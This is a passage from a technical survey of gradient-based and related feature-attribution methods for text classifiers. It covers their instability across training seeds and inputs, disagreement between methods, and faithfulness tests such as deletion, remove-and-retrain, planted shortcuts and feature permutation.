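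Errors in the training data can have the same effect. According to a Universal Dependencies note on French, some acronyms still have the tag X because nobody has corrected them yet. A tagger trained on these texts could learn to repeat the mistake.

A gradient with respect to the share of X measures the network's response to the tagger's label, and it is correct for that label even if every X is a mistake. The response to a linguistic property also depends on how the tagger labels that property. Suppose the tagger labels one abbreviation in ten X and the other nine proper nouns. Let g_X and g_P be the partial derivatives of a logit with respect to the two raw shares. If the share of abbreviations rises by a small amount δ, and the shares of all other tags fall to make room, the direct effect of the added abbreviations on the logit is

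δ × (0.1 g_X + 0.9 g_P).

The gradient for proper nouns therefore counts nine times as much as the gradient for X. A network could have a large gradient for X but hardly respond to abbreviations, or have a gradient of zero for X and still respond strongly to them.

The label can also change while the texts stay the same, as it did when the update to spaCy's tables moved list item markers from punctuation to X. If the tagger recognises ten such markers in a prompt of 200 tokens, the prompt's share of X is five percentage points higher under the new table. That increase is larger than the average share of X in any of the seven datasets. A classifier trained with the old table could assign the prompt to a different domain after the update.

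Researchers who want to interpret a high score for X should therefore report the software version, count the detailed tags grouped under X, and read a sample of the tokens in each class. They can also correct the tags in that sample by hand and run the trained classifier again. If the predictions change, the classifier was using the tagger's mistakes.

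## How far rankings change between training runs, inputs and methods

Retraining the classifier with another random seed, changing a text slightly or switching to another explanation method can each put different features at the top of a ranking, even if the features and the tagger stay the same. If retraining changes the ranking, one network's ranking is weak evidence about the task or the language. If a tiny change to a text changes the ranking, the gradient at that text is not typical of nearby inputs. If two methods give different rankings for the same network and text, either one of the methods is wrong or they measure different things.

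### Retraining a text classifier

Random choices enter training through the starting weights, the order of the texts and dropout, which switches off random units. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained each of their text classifiers ten times with different seeds. On average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. They scored words mostly by attention, but found similar patterns with gradient magnitudes and LIME. As a remedy, they propose averaging the weights over all training steps, which cut the standard deviation of accuracy by 72% on average.

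Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested gradients more directly. They added a small classification network (the head) to each of four pretrained language models, which were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. They used four tasks: judging the sentiment of financial headlines, film-review sentences and whole film reviews, and guessing a person's profession from a biography. They trained each of the 16 combinations of model and task twice, with different starting weights in the head. The two versions gave the same label to 88–98% of test texts, and the comparison covers only those texts.

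For each text, they took the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens in each version. The overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one set. They also compared the first trained classifier with a copy whose head had new random weights.

| Score | Overlap between two trained versions | Overlap between trained and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (L2 norm) | 68% | 69% |
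| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

Two random quarters of a long text would overlap by about 14%. An average overlap of 68% means that the two versions share about four in five of their top tokens, so gradient rankings were far from random. The overlap varied widely between texts, though. For one film-review sentence, both versions had the same top five tokens, including "infectious" and "fable". For another, their top six shared only "at" and "yarn". One version's list also included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the other's included "heart" and "suspense".

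The 69% is more troubling because, for gradients, a trained classifier's top tokens agreed as well with those of a classifier with a random head as with those of a second trained classifier. This may be because, by the chain rule, a token's gradient is the gradient of the head multiplied by a matrix of derivatives from the language model beneath it. If this matrix is large for one token and small for another, the first token gets the larger gradient norm with almost any head. The ranking then mostly reflects how the language model processes the sentence, and only a little of what the head learned from the labels. The gradients may still be correct for both classifiers, but it would be a mistake to treat the top tokens as evidence of what training taught the classifier.

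### News, opinion and ten-word sentences

Two later studies used many more training runs, but both scored tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of gradients. LRP starts from the output score and passes shares of it back through the layers to the tokens.

Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained the French language model CamemBERT 200 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces. For two short news texts, the correlations between the token scores of different networks were only 0.15 and 0.39. They were similar (0.15 and 0.42) among the 100 most accurate networks, whose accuracies of 95.4–96.6% did not differ significantly. On one article, two networks gave high scores to punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while a third gave them to nouns such as "parties" and "government".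 A linguist would conclude from the first two networks that style marks a text as news, and from the third that subject matter does.

They also trained a logistic regression on 19 linguistic features, such as the use of adjectives, negation and first-person pronouns. It was less accurate, at 88.9%, but training always reached the same weights, so its explanations did not depend on the seed, though they could still change with new training texts.

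In the follow-up, *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) asked what makes explanations stable. They again trained 200 networks for each dataset and, in the controlled experiments, kept 100 of about equal accuracy. They measured stability as the correlation between one network's token scores and the average scores of the other networks.

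The simplest task used 10,000 ten-word sentences, with the name "John" in one class and "James" in the other. Explanations were almost perfectly stable and put nearly all of the relevance on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence made the explanations slightly less stable. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For that class, the correlation fell to about 0.7. LRP scores only words that are present, so it had no definite word to highlight. A gradient with respect to a measured feature does not have this limitation, because a feature with a value of zero still has a derivative.

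The largest difference in stability was between real tasks, with explanations more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling news from opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary. The tasks also differ in language, text length and language model, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause.

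The correlations in the two studies are not on the same scale, because an average of many explanations contains less noise than a single one. If every pair of networks has a correlation of r, the correlation of one network with the average of m others is

r / √(r + (1 − r)/m),

which is close to √r for large m. The pairwise correlations of 0.15 and 0.39 would become about 0.38 and 0.62 on the newer scale, and the 0.7 corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.5. Explanations for the class without a marker were therefore less stable than 0.7 may suggest, but still more stable than those for the two French articles.

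For classifiers that use a few dozen linguistic features, the closest evidence comes from small networks trained on tables of measurements. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 networks for each. They used four explanation methods, including gradients. For the networks trained on tables, changing the starting weights generally reduced agreement on the top features more than changing the data order or dropout did. Retraining a classifier with the same starting weights and a new data order would therefore tend to make its ranking look more stable than it is.

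### When instability is faithful

Different rankings may each correctly describe a different network. Two networks that compute the same function have the same gradients, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance. So if two networks have different gradients at a text, they compute different functions, however often their labels agree. Zafar and colleagues describe their pairs of classifiers as almost functionally equivalent, but agreeing on labels is a much weaker condition than computing the same function.

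Suppose "refund" and "unacceptable" always occur together in the training e-mails. One network may detect complaints by the first word and another by the second. The networks label every training e-mail the same way but have different gradients, and each set of gradients correctly reflects the word its network uses. The difference will matter when an e-mail contains only one of the words. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) shows something similar in programs that choose a series of actions. Programs that behaved identically but had different attributions began to behave differently when conditions changed.

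This reply helps an auditor of one network, but not a linguist who wants to learn about the language. It also doesn't cover networks that differ only at inputs no text produces, such as shares that don't sum to one.

High stability doesn't prove that a method is faithful, since ranking tokens alphabetically would give the same order for every network. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) shows formally that scores that settle on arbitrary but distinct constants are perfectly stable. The order of nearly tied features can change even with a faithful method, so a researcher should worry more when a feature moves from the top of the ranking to the middle.

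### Nearly identical texts

A network built from ReLUs divides its input space into regions. Within each region the gradient is constant, and at the borders it can jump even though the output has no jump. Suppose a spam filter responds to the stronger of two cues, the standardised rates of exclamation marks (x₁) and capital letters (x₂):

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

An e-mail with cues of (0.51, 0.50) has an output of 0.51 and a gradient of (1, 0). Changing the cues to (0.50, 0.51) leaves the output the same but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which reverses the ranking of the two cues.

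*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a measure of this kind of instability, the average distance between the explanation at a text and the explanations at nearby points. Around either e-mail, about half of the nearby points lie across the border, where the gradient is √2 away from the e-mail's own, so the average distance is about 0.7 even in a very small neighbourhood.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found such fluctuations in an image classifier. As they moved from one photograph to another that looked the same, the partial derivatives for a pixel changed sharply, while the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at n noisy copies of the input:

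SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), where εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

For the spam filter, the average derivative for exclamation marks approaches Φ((x₁ − x₂)/(σ√2)) as n grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, the two e-mails get smoothed gradients of (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). The ranking still reverses between them, but the scores now correctly show that the cues matter about equally near these e-mails.

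Smoothing needs n gradients instead of one and adds randomness of its own. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement in their images beyond 50 samples, but with 50 samples the smoothed gradient would put the two cues in the wrong order in about 30% of attempts. Smoothing also blurs real differences. At (0.7, 0.5), a small change in capital letters has no effect on the output, but the smoothed derivative for capital letters is 0.08. The user also has to choose σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10–20% of the range of pixel values, which they chose by looking at the images because they had no ground truth. They acknowledge that the noisy originals may have been faithful.

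*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that Seo and co-workers concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. This is true of the classifier's own gradient, which SmoothGrad leaves unchanged, but not of the average gradient SmoothGrad computes, which approaches the gradient of a smoothed classifier.

In Zafar and colleagues' experiments on text, SmoothGrad did not increase the overlap between training runs. With the default noise, it gave almost the same scores as plain gradients. With the noise level that did best in a deletion test, the overlap was 67%, compared with 68% for plain gradients. This is unsurprising, because averaging over noisy inputs to one network cannot remove differences between networks. Noise also moves embeddings away from real words, and linguistic shares no longer sum to one if independent noise is added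 to them. For shares, a researcher could instead average the gradients over versions of the text that each leave out one sentence.

These jumps affect a global ranking less because it averages over many texts. For the spam filter, the mean absolute gradient of exclamation marks is the fraction of e-mails in which they are the stronger cue, and tiny changes to the e-mails would hardly affect that fraction. Developers can still deliberately distort a global ranking by training the classifier to give misleading gradients without changing its predictions.

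### Six methods on one network

In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared six methods on a single DistilBERT network that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, they took the four highest-scoring tokens, because human annotators had marked an average of four words as important.

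The methods fell into two groups that preferred different word classes. Plain gradients, SHAP and LIME had preferences similar to those of the human annotators. Gradient times input and two versions of integrated gradients chose punctuation for roughly 10% of their top tokens. A full stop can hardly indicate the answer here, since nearly every sentence ends with one. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find the right part of the sentence but miss the exact word.

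Plain gradients and gradient times input both picked at least one word in 1,963 phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". Plain gradients picked the noun in 1,951 of them. In 899 of these, gradient times input picked the determiner. A researcher who pools token scores by part of speech could therefore conclude from plain gradients that the network responds mainly to nouns, and from gradient times input that determiners matter just as much.

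Some of this disagreement is expected, because gradient times input estimates contribution rather than sensitivity and can be negative. A token that counts strongly against the predicted label may have a high gradient norm but rank last by the signed score.

Kamp and colleagues then asked whether methods agree better on phrases than on individual tokens. For each method, they selected the tokens whose scores were above average and higher than their neighbours', so the number of top tokens varied between texts. They then divided each sentence into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one top token. On their agreement scale, 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means identical selections. Average agreement between two methods rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases, while a random baseline rose from 0.54 to 0.57.

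That baseline assumes four selected tokens, but the variable rule selects up to about seven, which makes chance agreement more likely. A later test in the paper uses a fairer baseline, shuffling each method's own scores and applying the same selection rule. Agreement between the shuffled scores averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The methods beat this baseline by about 0.03 in both cases, so most of the difference in agreement between phrases and tokens is due to chance.

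Gradient times input and integrated gradients often failed to beat the shuffled baseline until Kamp and colleagues changed the rule to ignore negative scores. The researchers speculate that these two methods are less faithful, since independent methods that reach the same result are more likely to be right. This argument is weak where methods share a design. SHAP and LIME agreed the most, at 0.78 for tokens, but both remove tokens and observe the output, so they can make the same errors.

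### Whether coarser scores are steadier

The sum of a sentence's token scores should vary less between training runs, relative to its size, than the individual scores do, if those scores change independently. With 20 tokens, the sum is 20 times the average token score, but its random variation is only √20, or about 4.5, times that of a single token. This advantage disappears if retraining raises or lowers all the scores in a sentence together.

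*More Than Words* tested this with SHAP and integrated gradients on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, using the same four language models and overlap measure as Zafar and colleagues. In 8 of 12 cases with SHAP, the top quarter of sentences overlapped more between training runs than the top quarter of tokens. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in both runs for 53% of texts, while the top tokens never were. All four exceptions were on Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences, compared with about ten for texts in the other datasets. The advantage may therefore come from having few units to rank rather than from using sentences.

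For integrated gradients, sentence scores were more stable in seven cases and tied in one. But in 10 of 12 cases, sentence scores also overlapped more between a trained classifier and one with a random head. The added stability may therefore come partly from properties of the text or the language model that are unrelated to the task.

SHAP's random sampling also makes its scores vary on a single network. Scoring whole sentences directly raised the overlap between repeated calculations by 12 to 67 percentage points. Adding up token scores to get sentence scores usually lowered the overlap slightly, so the improvement came from having fewer scores to estimate. Plain gradients involve no sampling, so this improvement doesn't apply to them.

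The results do not apply to gradient norms, which do not add up to the model's output. *More Than Words* excludes plain gradients from its sentence scores for this reason.

If two measured features are near copies, such as whitespace and the unresolved label "dep", their joint score stays about the same when retraining moves weight from one to the other. Scores grouped by linguistic category do change, because whitespace is grouped with parts of speech and "dep" with dependency labels. If retraining moved 0.5 of the score from whitespace to "dep", the summed score for parts of speech would fall by 0.5 and the score for dependency labels would rise by 0.5. A reader might take this for a shift from word classes to syntax, although the network would respond to layout just as before.

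### Publishing the spread

A researcher can show most of this variation by training several networks and reporting each feature's rank in each one. The table gives an invented example with four features and five seeds.

| Feature | Ranks with seeds 1–5 | Median | Range | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 2, 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 1–4 | 3 |
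| Unresolved | 4, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 3 | 2–4 | 2 |
| Adverbs | 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 | 3 | 3–4 | 0 |

Pronouns reliably rank near the top. The ranks of whitespace and the unresolved label vary widely, and one tends to be low when the other is high, which suggests that they share credit for the same property. Seed 1 alone would put whitespace second and the unresolved label last, while seed 2 gives the reverse.

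Such ranges can be wide. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one case, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh of 20 in another, although the two models had nearly identical accuracy. A range from lowest to highest can widen but not narrow as seeds are added, so studies need to report the number of seeds with it. With 20 or more seeds, the range that covers the middle 80% of runs is easier to compare between studies.

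Even many seeds cover only the networks that one training procedure tends to find, so a feature that ranks high with every seed may just be one that this procedure favors. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes a broader measure by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, called model class reliance, which shows how much a feature's importance varies across a whole class of models. A feature that is important in all well-performing models of a class is probably hard to replace.

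The overlap between two rankings' top features is a useful summary, but it should be reported with the overlap expected by chance. Two random top fives share 1.4 features on average when drawn from 18 parts of speech, but only 0.4 when drawn from 63 features. Sharing two of five is therefore unremarkable with 18 features but well above chance with 63. The networks being compared should also have similar accuracy, since a poorly trained network can have a different ranking because it has learned less.

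Agreement between seeds can also help select useful tokens, even when the explanations from single networks are unstable. Bogaert and colleagues took ten of their CamemBERT networks and kept only tokens that ranked among the top hundred in at least five. They used these tokens to design nine new linguistic features, including the rates of discourse markers and verbs of quotation. Adding these features to the logistic regression raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 80.6% on articles from a different newspaper. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) similarly finds that a set of models can come closer to the true attributions than one model.

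Retraining time depends on the classifier. CamemBERT took about eight minutes to train on one graphics processor, so 200 runs take about 27 hours. The logistic regression took half a second, and small networks on linguistic features are also quick to retrain.

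## Testing a ranking against the model's behaviour

Two methods or two training runs can agree on a ranking that is wrong about the model. To check a ranking directly, researchers change the top-ranked inputs and measure how the model's predictions or accuracy respond. If the ranking is faithful, these changes should have a larger effect than changes to other inputs. However, there are several ways to remove an input, and each can make a ranking look more or less faithful than it is.

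### Deleting the top-ranked tokens

The most common test deletes the k highest-ranked tokens from a text and records how far the score of the predicted class falls. A companion test keeps only those k tokens. With f for the score, usually a probability,

comprehensiveness = f(whole text) − f(text without the top k),

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(top k alone).

A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency value near zero. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes sufficiency as a test of whether the selected tokens contain enough of the information the model used.

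Suppose a complaint detector has a constant of −1 and adds 2 to the logit for "refund", 1 for "broken" and 0.2 for "please". The e-mail "Please refund this broken kettle" has a logit of 2.2 and a complaint probability of 0.90. The table shows how far the probability falls under two rankings.

| Ranking | Top 1 deleted | Top 2 deleted | Top 3 deleted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund, broken, please | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
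| please, refund, broken | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Researchers call the average over cut-offs AOPC, short for area over the perturbation curve. A ranking's AOPC needs to be compared with that of random rankings, because deleting words in any order tends to lower the score eventually. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* notes that comprehensiveness also rises with the fraction of words removed. A fair comparison therefore removes the same number of words under each ranking.

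*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts changed labels instead of falls in probability. In the example, deleting "refund" leaves the probability at 0.55, so the label stays the same and the deletion counts as having no effect. This measure is coarser, but it doesn't depend on how confident the model is. Doubling every logit would change the numbers in the table but not the labels.

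Gradient magnitudes are at a disadvantage in these tests because they have no sign. If the e-mail also contained "thanks", with a weight of −1.5, a ranking by magnitude would correctly put it second, but deleting it would raise the complaint probability. A signed score such as gradient times input would put "thanks" last and so do better. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests both signed and absolute variants of existing scores, which at least makes this difference visible.

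AOPC scores are also hard to compare between models. For example, a model might output 1 if all four words of a text are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting any word lowers the output to 0, so every ranking has an AOPC of 1. If another model outputs 1 when at least one of the words is present, its output stays at 1 until the last word is deleted, so every ranking has an AOPC of 0.25. The difference comes from the models, not the rankings. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes this point with toy models and proposes rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model. Finding these limits exactly requires searching through the possible deletion orders, and a ten-word text has 3.6 million of them.

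### Texts unlike any the model has seen

Without its top two words, the e-mail reads "Please this kettle". The training data contained no such text, and the model's score may fall because the sentence is ungrammatical rather than because "refund" is missing. Replacing words with a mask token doesn't necessarily help, since many classifiers are fine-tuned without that token. Comparing the result with random deletions partly solves the problem, because those also break sentences, but deleting a verb may disrupt a sentence more than deleting an adjective.

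*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes softer versions of both measures. They keep every token but randomly set some coordinates of its embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, a token with a normalised score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its coordinates, and one with a score of 0.1 loses about 10%. This avoids gaps in the sentence, but the altered vectors don't correspond to words. The result depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so a method that gave every token a score near 1 would erase almost the whole text and appear highly comprehensive.

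### Current results on text

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared attribution methods on 500 test examples from SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and IMDb, a set of full reviews. Its measure, DiffID, is the average score as tokens are inserted into an empty input minus the average score as tokens are deleted. A higher DiffID is better.

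| Task and model | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.238 | **0.272** |
| SST-2, BERT-base | 0.238 | **0.268** |
| IMDb, BERT-base | 0.215 | **0.228** |
| IMDb, BERT-large | **0.195** | 0.162 |

Integrated gradients did better in three cases, but the other method did better when a larger version of BERT classified the same kind of reviews. Its lead there was as large as that of integrated gradients on SST-2. The experiment doesn't show why the order reversed, and with one result per model, the reversal could partly reflect the particular networks. Someone with a new classifier can't safely choose between the two methods from this table.

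The choice of output matters here too. The attributions explain the class probability, and when Kim and colleagues explained the logit instead in their image experiments, their own method's DiffID fell in all nine settings.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *DeepFaith*. They ranked nine methods on each of ten faithfulness measures and averaged the ranks, so 1 is best. The text tasks were IMDb and AG News (sorting news articles by topic). Occlusion removes one token at a time and records the change in the output.

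| Task and model | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, LSTM | 5.2 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| IMDb, transformer | 5.9 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| AG News, LSTM | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| AG News, transformer | 5.8 | 5.9 | 2.7 |

Integrated gradients clearly beat plain gradients only on IMDb with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Occlusion did well, which is unsurprising because most of the measures also remove inputs and watch the output. Removing inputs doesn't guarantee success, though, since feature ablation also does this and had average ranks between 5.1 and 8.5. The paper's new method ranked first or tied for first on all four tasks, but Guo and colleagues had trained it to do well on these measures.

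They also tested small networks on tables of measurements. These networks are closer to classifiers that use linguistic features. Plain and integrated gradients tied with an average rank of 2.8 for predicting age groups from health data, and had average ranks of 4.9 and 5.2 for predicting a wholesale customer's type from sales. On this evidence, the extra computation for integrated gradients brings little benefit in such models, though average ranks don't show how large the differences are.

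### Removing words and retraining

Deletion may be a poor test because the model has never seen damaged texts. One remedy is to train it on them. Hooker and co-workers introduced this idea for images as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to text.

One way to test a ranking is to mask the top-ranked tokens in every text, train a new model on the masked texts and measure its accuracy. The next round computes new importance scores with the new model, masks more tokens and trains again. Repeating this gives a curve of accuracy against the share of tokens masked. A ranking passes if its curve falls below the curve for random masking.

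The new scores are needed because some cues, such as "refund" and "unacceptable", are redundant. If the first round masks only "refund", the new model can still use "unacceptable". The new scores then rank "unacceptable" first, the next round masks it, and accuracy falls.

Madsen and colleagues tested four importance measures on eight datasets with LSTM models and RoBERTa. A measure's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, which contradicted the general conclusions of earlier evaluations. The 2026 reversal between BERT-base and BERT-large fits this finding.

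When a researcher masks a word and retrains the classifier, the resulting accuracy belongs to a new model and depends on what information remains in the data. Suppose word A predicts the label with 90% accuracy and word B with 85%, and the original network happens to use only B. A faithful ranking puts B first. If the researcher masks B and retrains, the new network learns to use A, and accuracy rises from 85% to 90%. Masking A instead leaves accuracy at 85%. The unfaithful ranking, which puts A first, therefore scores better on the test. Computing new scores at each step doesn't fix this, because retraining replaces the original network at the first step.

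The positions of the masks can also reveal the label. If a method tends to highlight the beginnings of positive reviews and the ends of negative ones, a new model trained on the masked reviews can tell the classes apart by where the masks are. Its accuracy then stays high even though the decisive words are missing. Kim and colleagues raise the same concern about the shape of deleted regions in images, and add a test that fills the gaps with estimated pixels.

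The later paper *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* avoids the retraining by including masked texts in the classifier's normal fine-tuning, so that masks are familiar to it. The test then masks the top 10% of tokens, recomputes the scores, masks another 10%, and continues until every token is masked. At each step, a statistical check detects masked texts that are still unlike the training data. Because the model stays the same throughout, a fall in accuracy below the random curve is evidence about that model. However, the developer has to train the classifier this way. An auditor with a finished classifier would have to fine-tune it again, and would then be testing a different model.

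### Planting a shortcut

Deletion and retraining both test a ranking without a known correct answer to compare it with. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues supplied one by building it into the training data.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* inserts invented tokens into copies of real examples and sets each copy's label by a rule. These copies enlarged the training set by 20%. With a single-token rule, one token means class 0 and another means class 1. With a token-in-context rule, the same tokens determine the label only if a third token is present. With an ordered-pair rule, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The blog version gives the example "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie", which belongs to class 0 because "zeroa" precedes "onea". With "zeroa" alone, the sentence keeps its original positive label. The researchers also added single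 tokens to ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that an odd token alone would not mark a text as artificial.

Two checks establish that the model uses the shortcut. The model must score almost perfectly on a test set where the shortcut rule determines every label, and a model trained only on the original data must perform at chance on the same set. The shortcut models scored at least 99.7%, and the ordinary models scored 50%. No other words in those texts could have helped, so the planted tokens must have decided the shortcut models' predictions. Accuracy on unmodified texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

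The main measure is precision, the share of the top one or two tokens in the ranking that were planted. The figures below are averages over the two film-review sets and a set of toxic comments, calculated from the published results. The gradient norm is the L2 norm. Integrated gradients use logits, with a zero baseline for the LSTM and a mask baseline for BERT.

| Model | Score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
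|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The best method for one model is the worst, or nearly the worst, for the other. The earlier precision figures favouring gradient times input came from the LSTM. For BERT, the plain gradient norm found nearly every planted token. Its lowest precision on any dataset was 0.87, for tokens in context in long reviews.

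A precision of about 0.5 on a two-token rule often means that a method finds one token and misses the other. For the LSTM on toxic comments with the token-in-context rule, someone using the gradient norm would have to read 26 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both.

Bastings and colleagues suggest that gradients are less noisy in BERT because its residual connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged. Layer normalisation, another feature of BERT, may explain why gradient times input fails. Soon after looking up the embeddings, BERT rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so making the vector longer before this step has no effect on the output. Gradient times input measures that effect, so at this point it would be zero for every token, apart from rounding errors, however important the token is. The cancellation is only partial if a method scores the word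 embedding before BERT adds information about position. The gradient norm doesn't have this problem because it covers changes in all directions. The layer normalisation explanation also fits the finding that integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests.

In these tests, precision depended heavily on the baseline. For the single-token rule on short review sentences, integrated gradients with BERT had a precision of 0.29 with the zero vector as baseline, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token. On long reviews, precision fell to 0.28 with the padding token and rose to 0.99 with the mask token. Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered precision with the mask token to 0.48 on short sentences and 0.80 on long reviews.

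Passing this test shows that a method can find strong, simple word cues in a given kind of model, but real cues are weaker and compete with others. The results also come from one training run per model and cover only cues made of words. The researchers recommend that anyone interested in syntactic shortcuts repeat the procedure with one. This is fairly easy for a classifier that uses measured features, because you can plant the rule in the feature table instead of the text.

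### Shuffling features and groups

Measured features can't be deleted, since every text has some value for each of them. Researchers instead shuffle one feature's values among the held-out texts and measure how much accuracy the model loses. The average loss over several shuffles is the permutation score used here. The model stays the same, so the score describes how much that model relies on the feature.

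In *Towards interpretable models for language proficiency assessment*, Allkivi (2026) used this test on classifiers that assign Estonian exam writings to four proficiency levels, from A2 (elementary) to C1 (advanced). Allkivi trained the classifiers on 600 texts from 2017–2020 and tested them on two sets, one of 120 texts from the same exams and one of 398 texts from 2010. Each feature was shuffled ten times.

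In a classifier with five vocabulary features, shuffling the number of different words lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points on the newer texts and 51 on the older ones. Shuffling corrected verb variation, another measure of vocabulary range, slightly raised accuracy on the older texts. Allkivi points out that this doesn't show that the classifier could do without it. The measures of vocabulary range have correlations above 0.7 with one another, so when one is shuffled, the others still carry much of the same information.

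The most reliable overall classifier used 23 features of four kinds. It classified 97.5% of the newer texts correctly. On the older texts, its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the four levels, was 79.6%. Allkivi added up the feature scores in each group. The last two columns show these totals divided by the number of features.

| Group | Features | Total, newer texts | Total, older texts | Average, newer texts | Average, older texts |
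|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and classes | 11 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| Text, sentence and word length | 6 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.027 | 0.055 |
| Vocabulary | 5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.040 |

Allkivi concludes from the totals that vocabulary matters least of the three groups, but its average score is higher than that of word forms and classes. Group size therefore affects permutation scores just as it affects gradients. The newer test set is also small. Each text accounts for 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, so the totals of 0.13 and 0.16 differ by fewer than four texts.

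Neither column measures how much the classifier relies on a whole group. The length features include the numbers of words, sentences and syllables, which are nearly copies of each other in exam texts. Suppose a classifier with perfect accuracy adds up ten copies of a normally distributed feature and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Shuffling one copy changes about 3.5% of predictions, so the ten scores add up to about 35 points. Shuffling all ten together lowers accuracy by 50 points, so adding up the single scores understates reliance on the group. It can also overstate reliance, for example when one feature cancels noise in another and neither is useful alone.

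A researcher who wants to rank groups should therefore shuffle each group as a unit, so that every text receives all of the group's values from one other text. This preserves relations within the group, so part-of-speech proportions still sum to 1, but it breaks relations between groups. A short letter may end up with the vocabulary count of a long essay, and the classifier's output for such a mixture may mean little. A similar objection applies to deletion. Swapping values only between texts that are similar in the other groups reduces the problem, but then the test measures only what the group adds to the others.

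Permutation is well suited to checking a grouped gradient ranking because differences between the two results can be informative. If a group has large gradients but shuffling its values barely lowers accuracy, either its features hardly vary, another group can replace it, or the resulting changes in output seldom move a text across the boundary between classes. If a group has small gradients but shuffling it lowers accuracy a lot, the model's output has probably levelled off at most of the texts.

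### The prompt study's formatting features

One experiment in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' prompt study is relevant to its gradient rankings, although they did not shuffle the features. They removed eight formatting-dependent features from the 55 in their routing classifier (17 parts of speech, 27 dependency labels and 11 basic statistics), retrained the classifier and compared the two versions on the new collections.

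Without formatting features, the average F1 on the new collections rose from 0.525 to 0.605, but in cross-validation on the old and new collections together it fell from 0.913 to 0.893. Formatting features therefore helped slightly when the training data included prompts from every collection, and hurt when it did not. This fits the gradient ranking for domain routing, in which whitespace came first. If a network responds strongly to layout and new collections use a different layout, removing layout information should help.

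The results by domain complicate this account. The table gives recall, the share of each domain's new prompts that the classifier recognised.

| Features | Business | Medical | Coding | Finance | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 0.121 | 0.973 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.264 |
| Without formatting (47) | 0.192 | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.751 | 0.243 |
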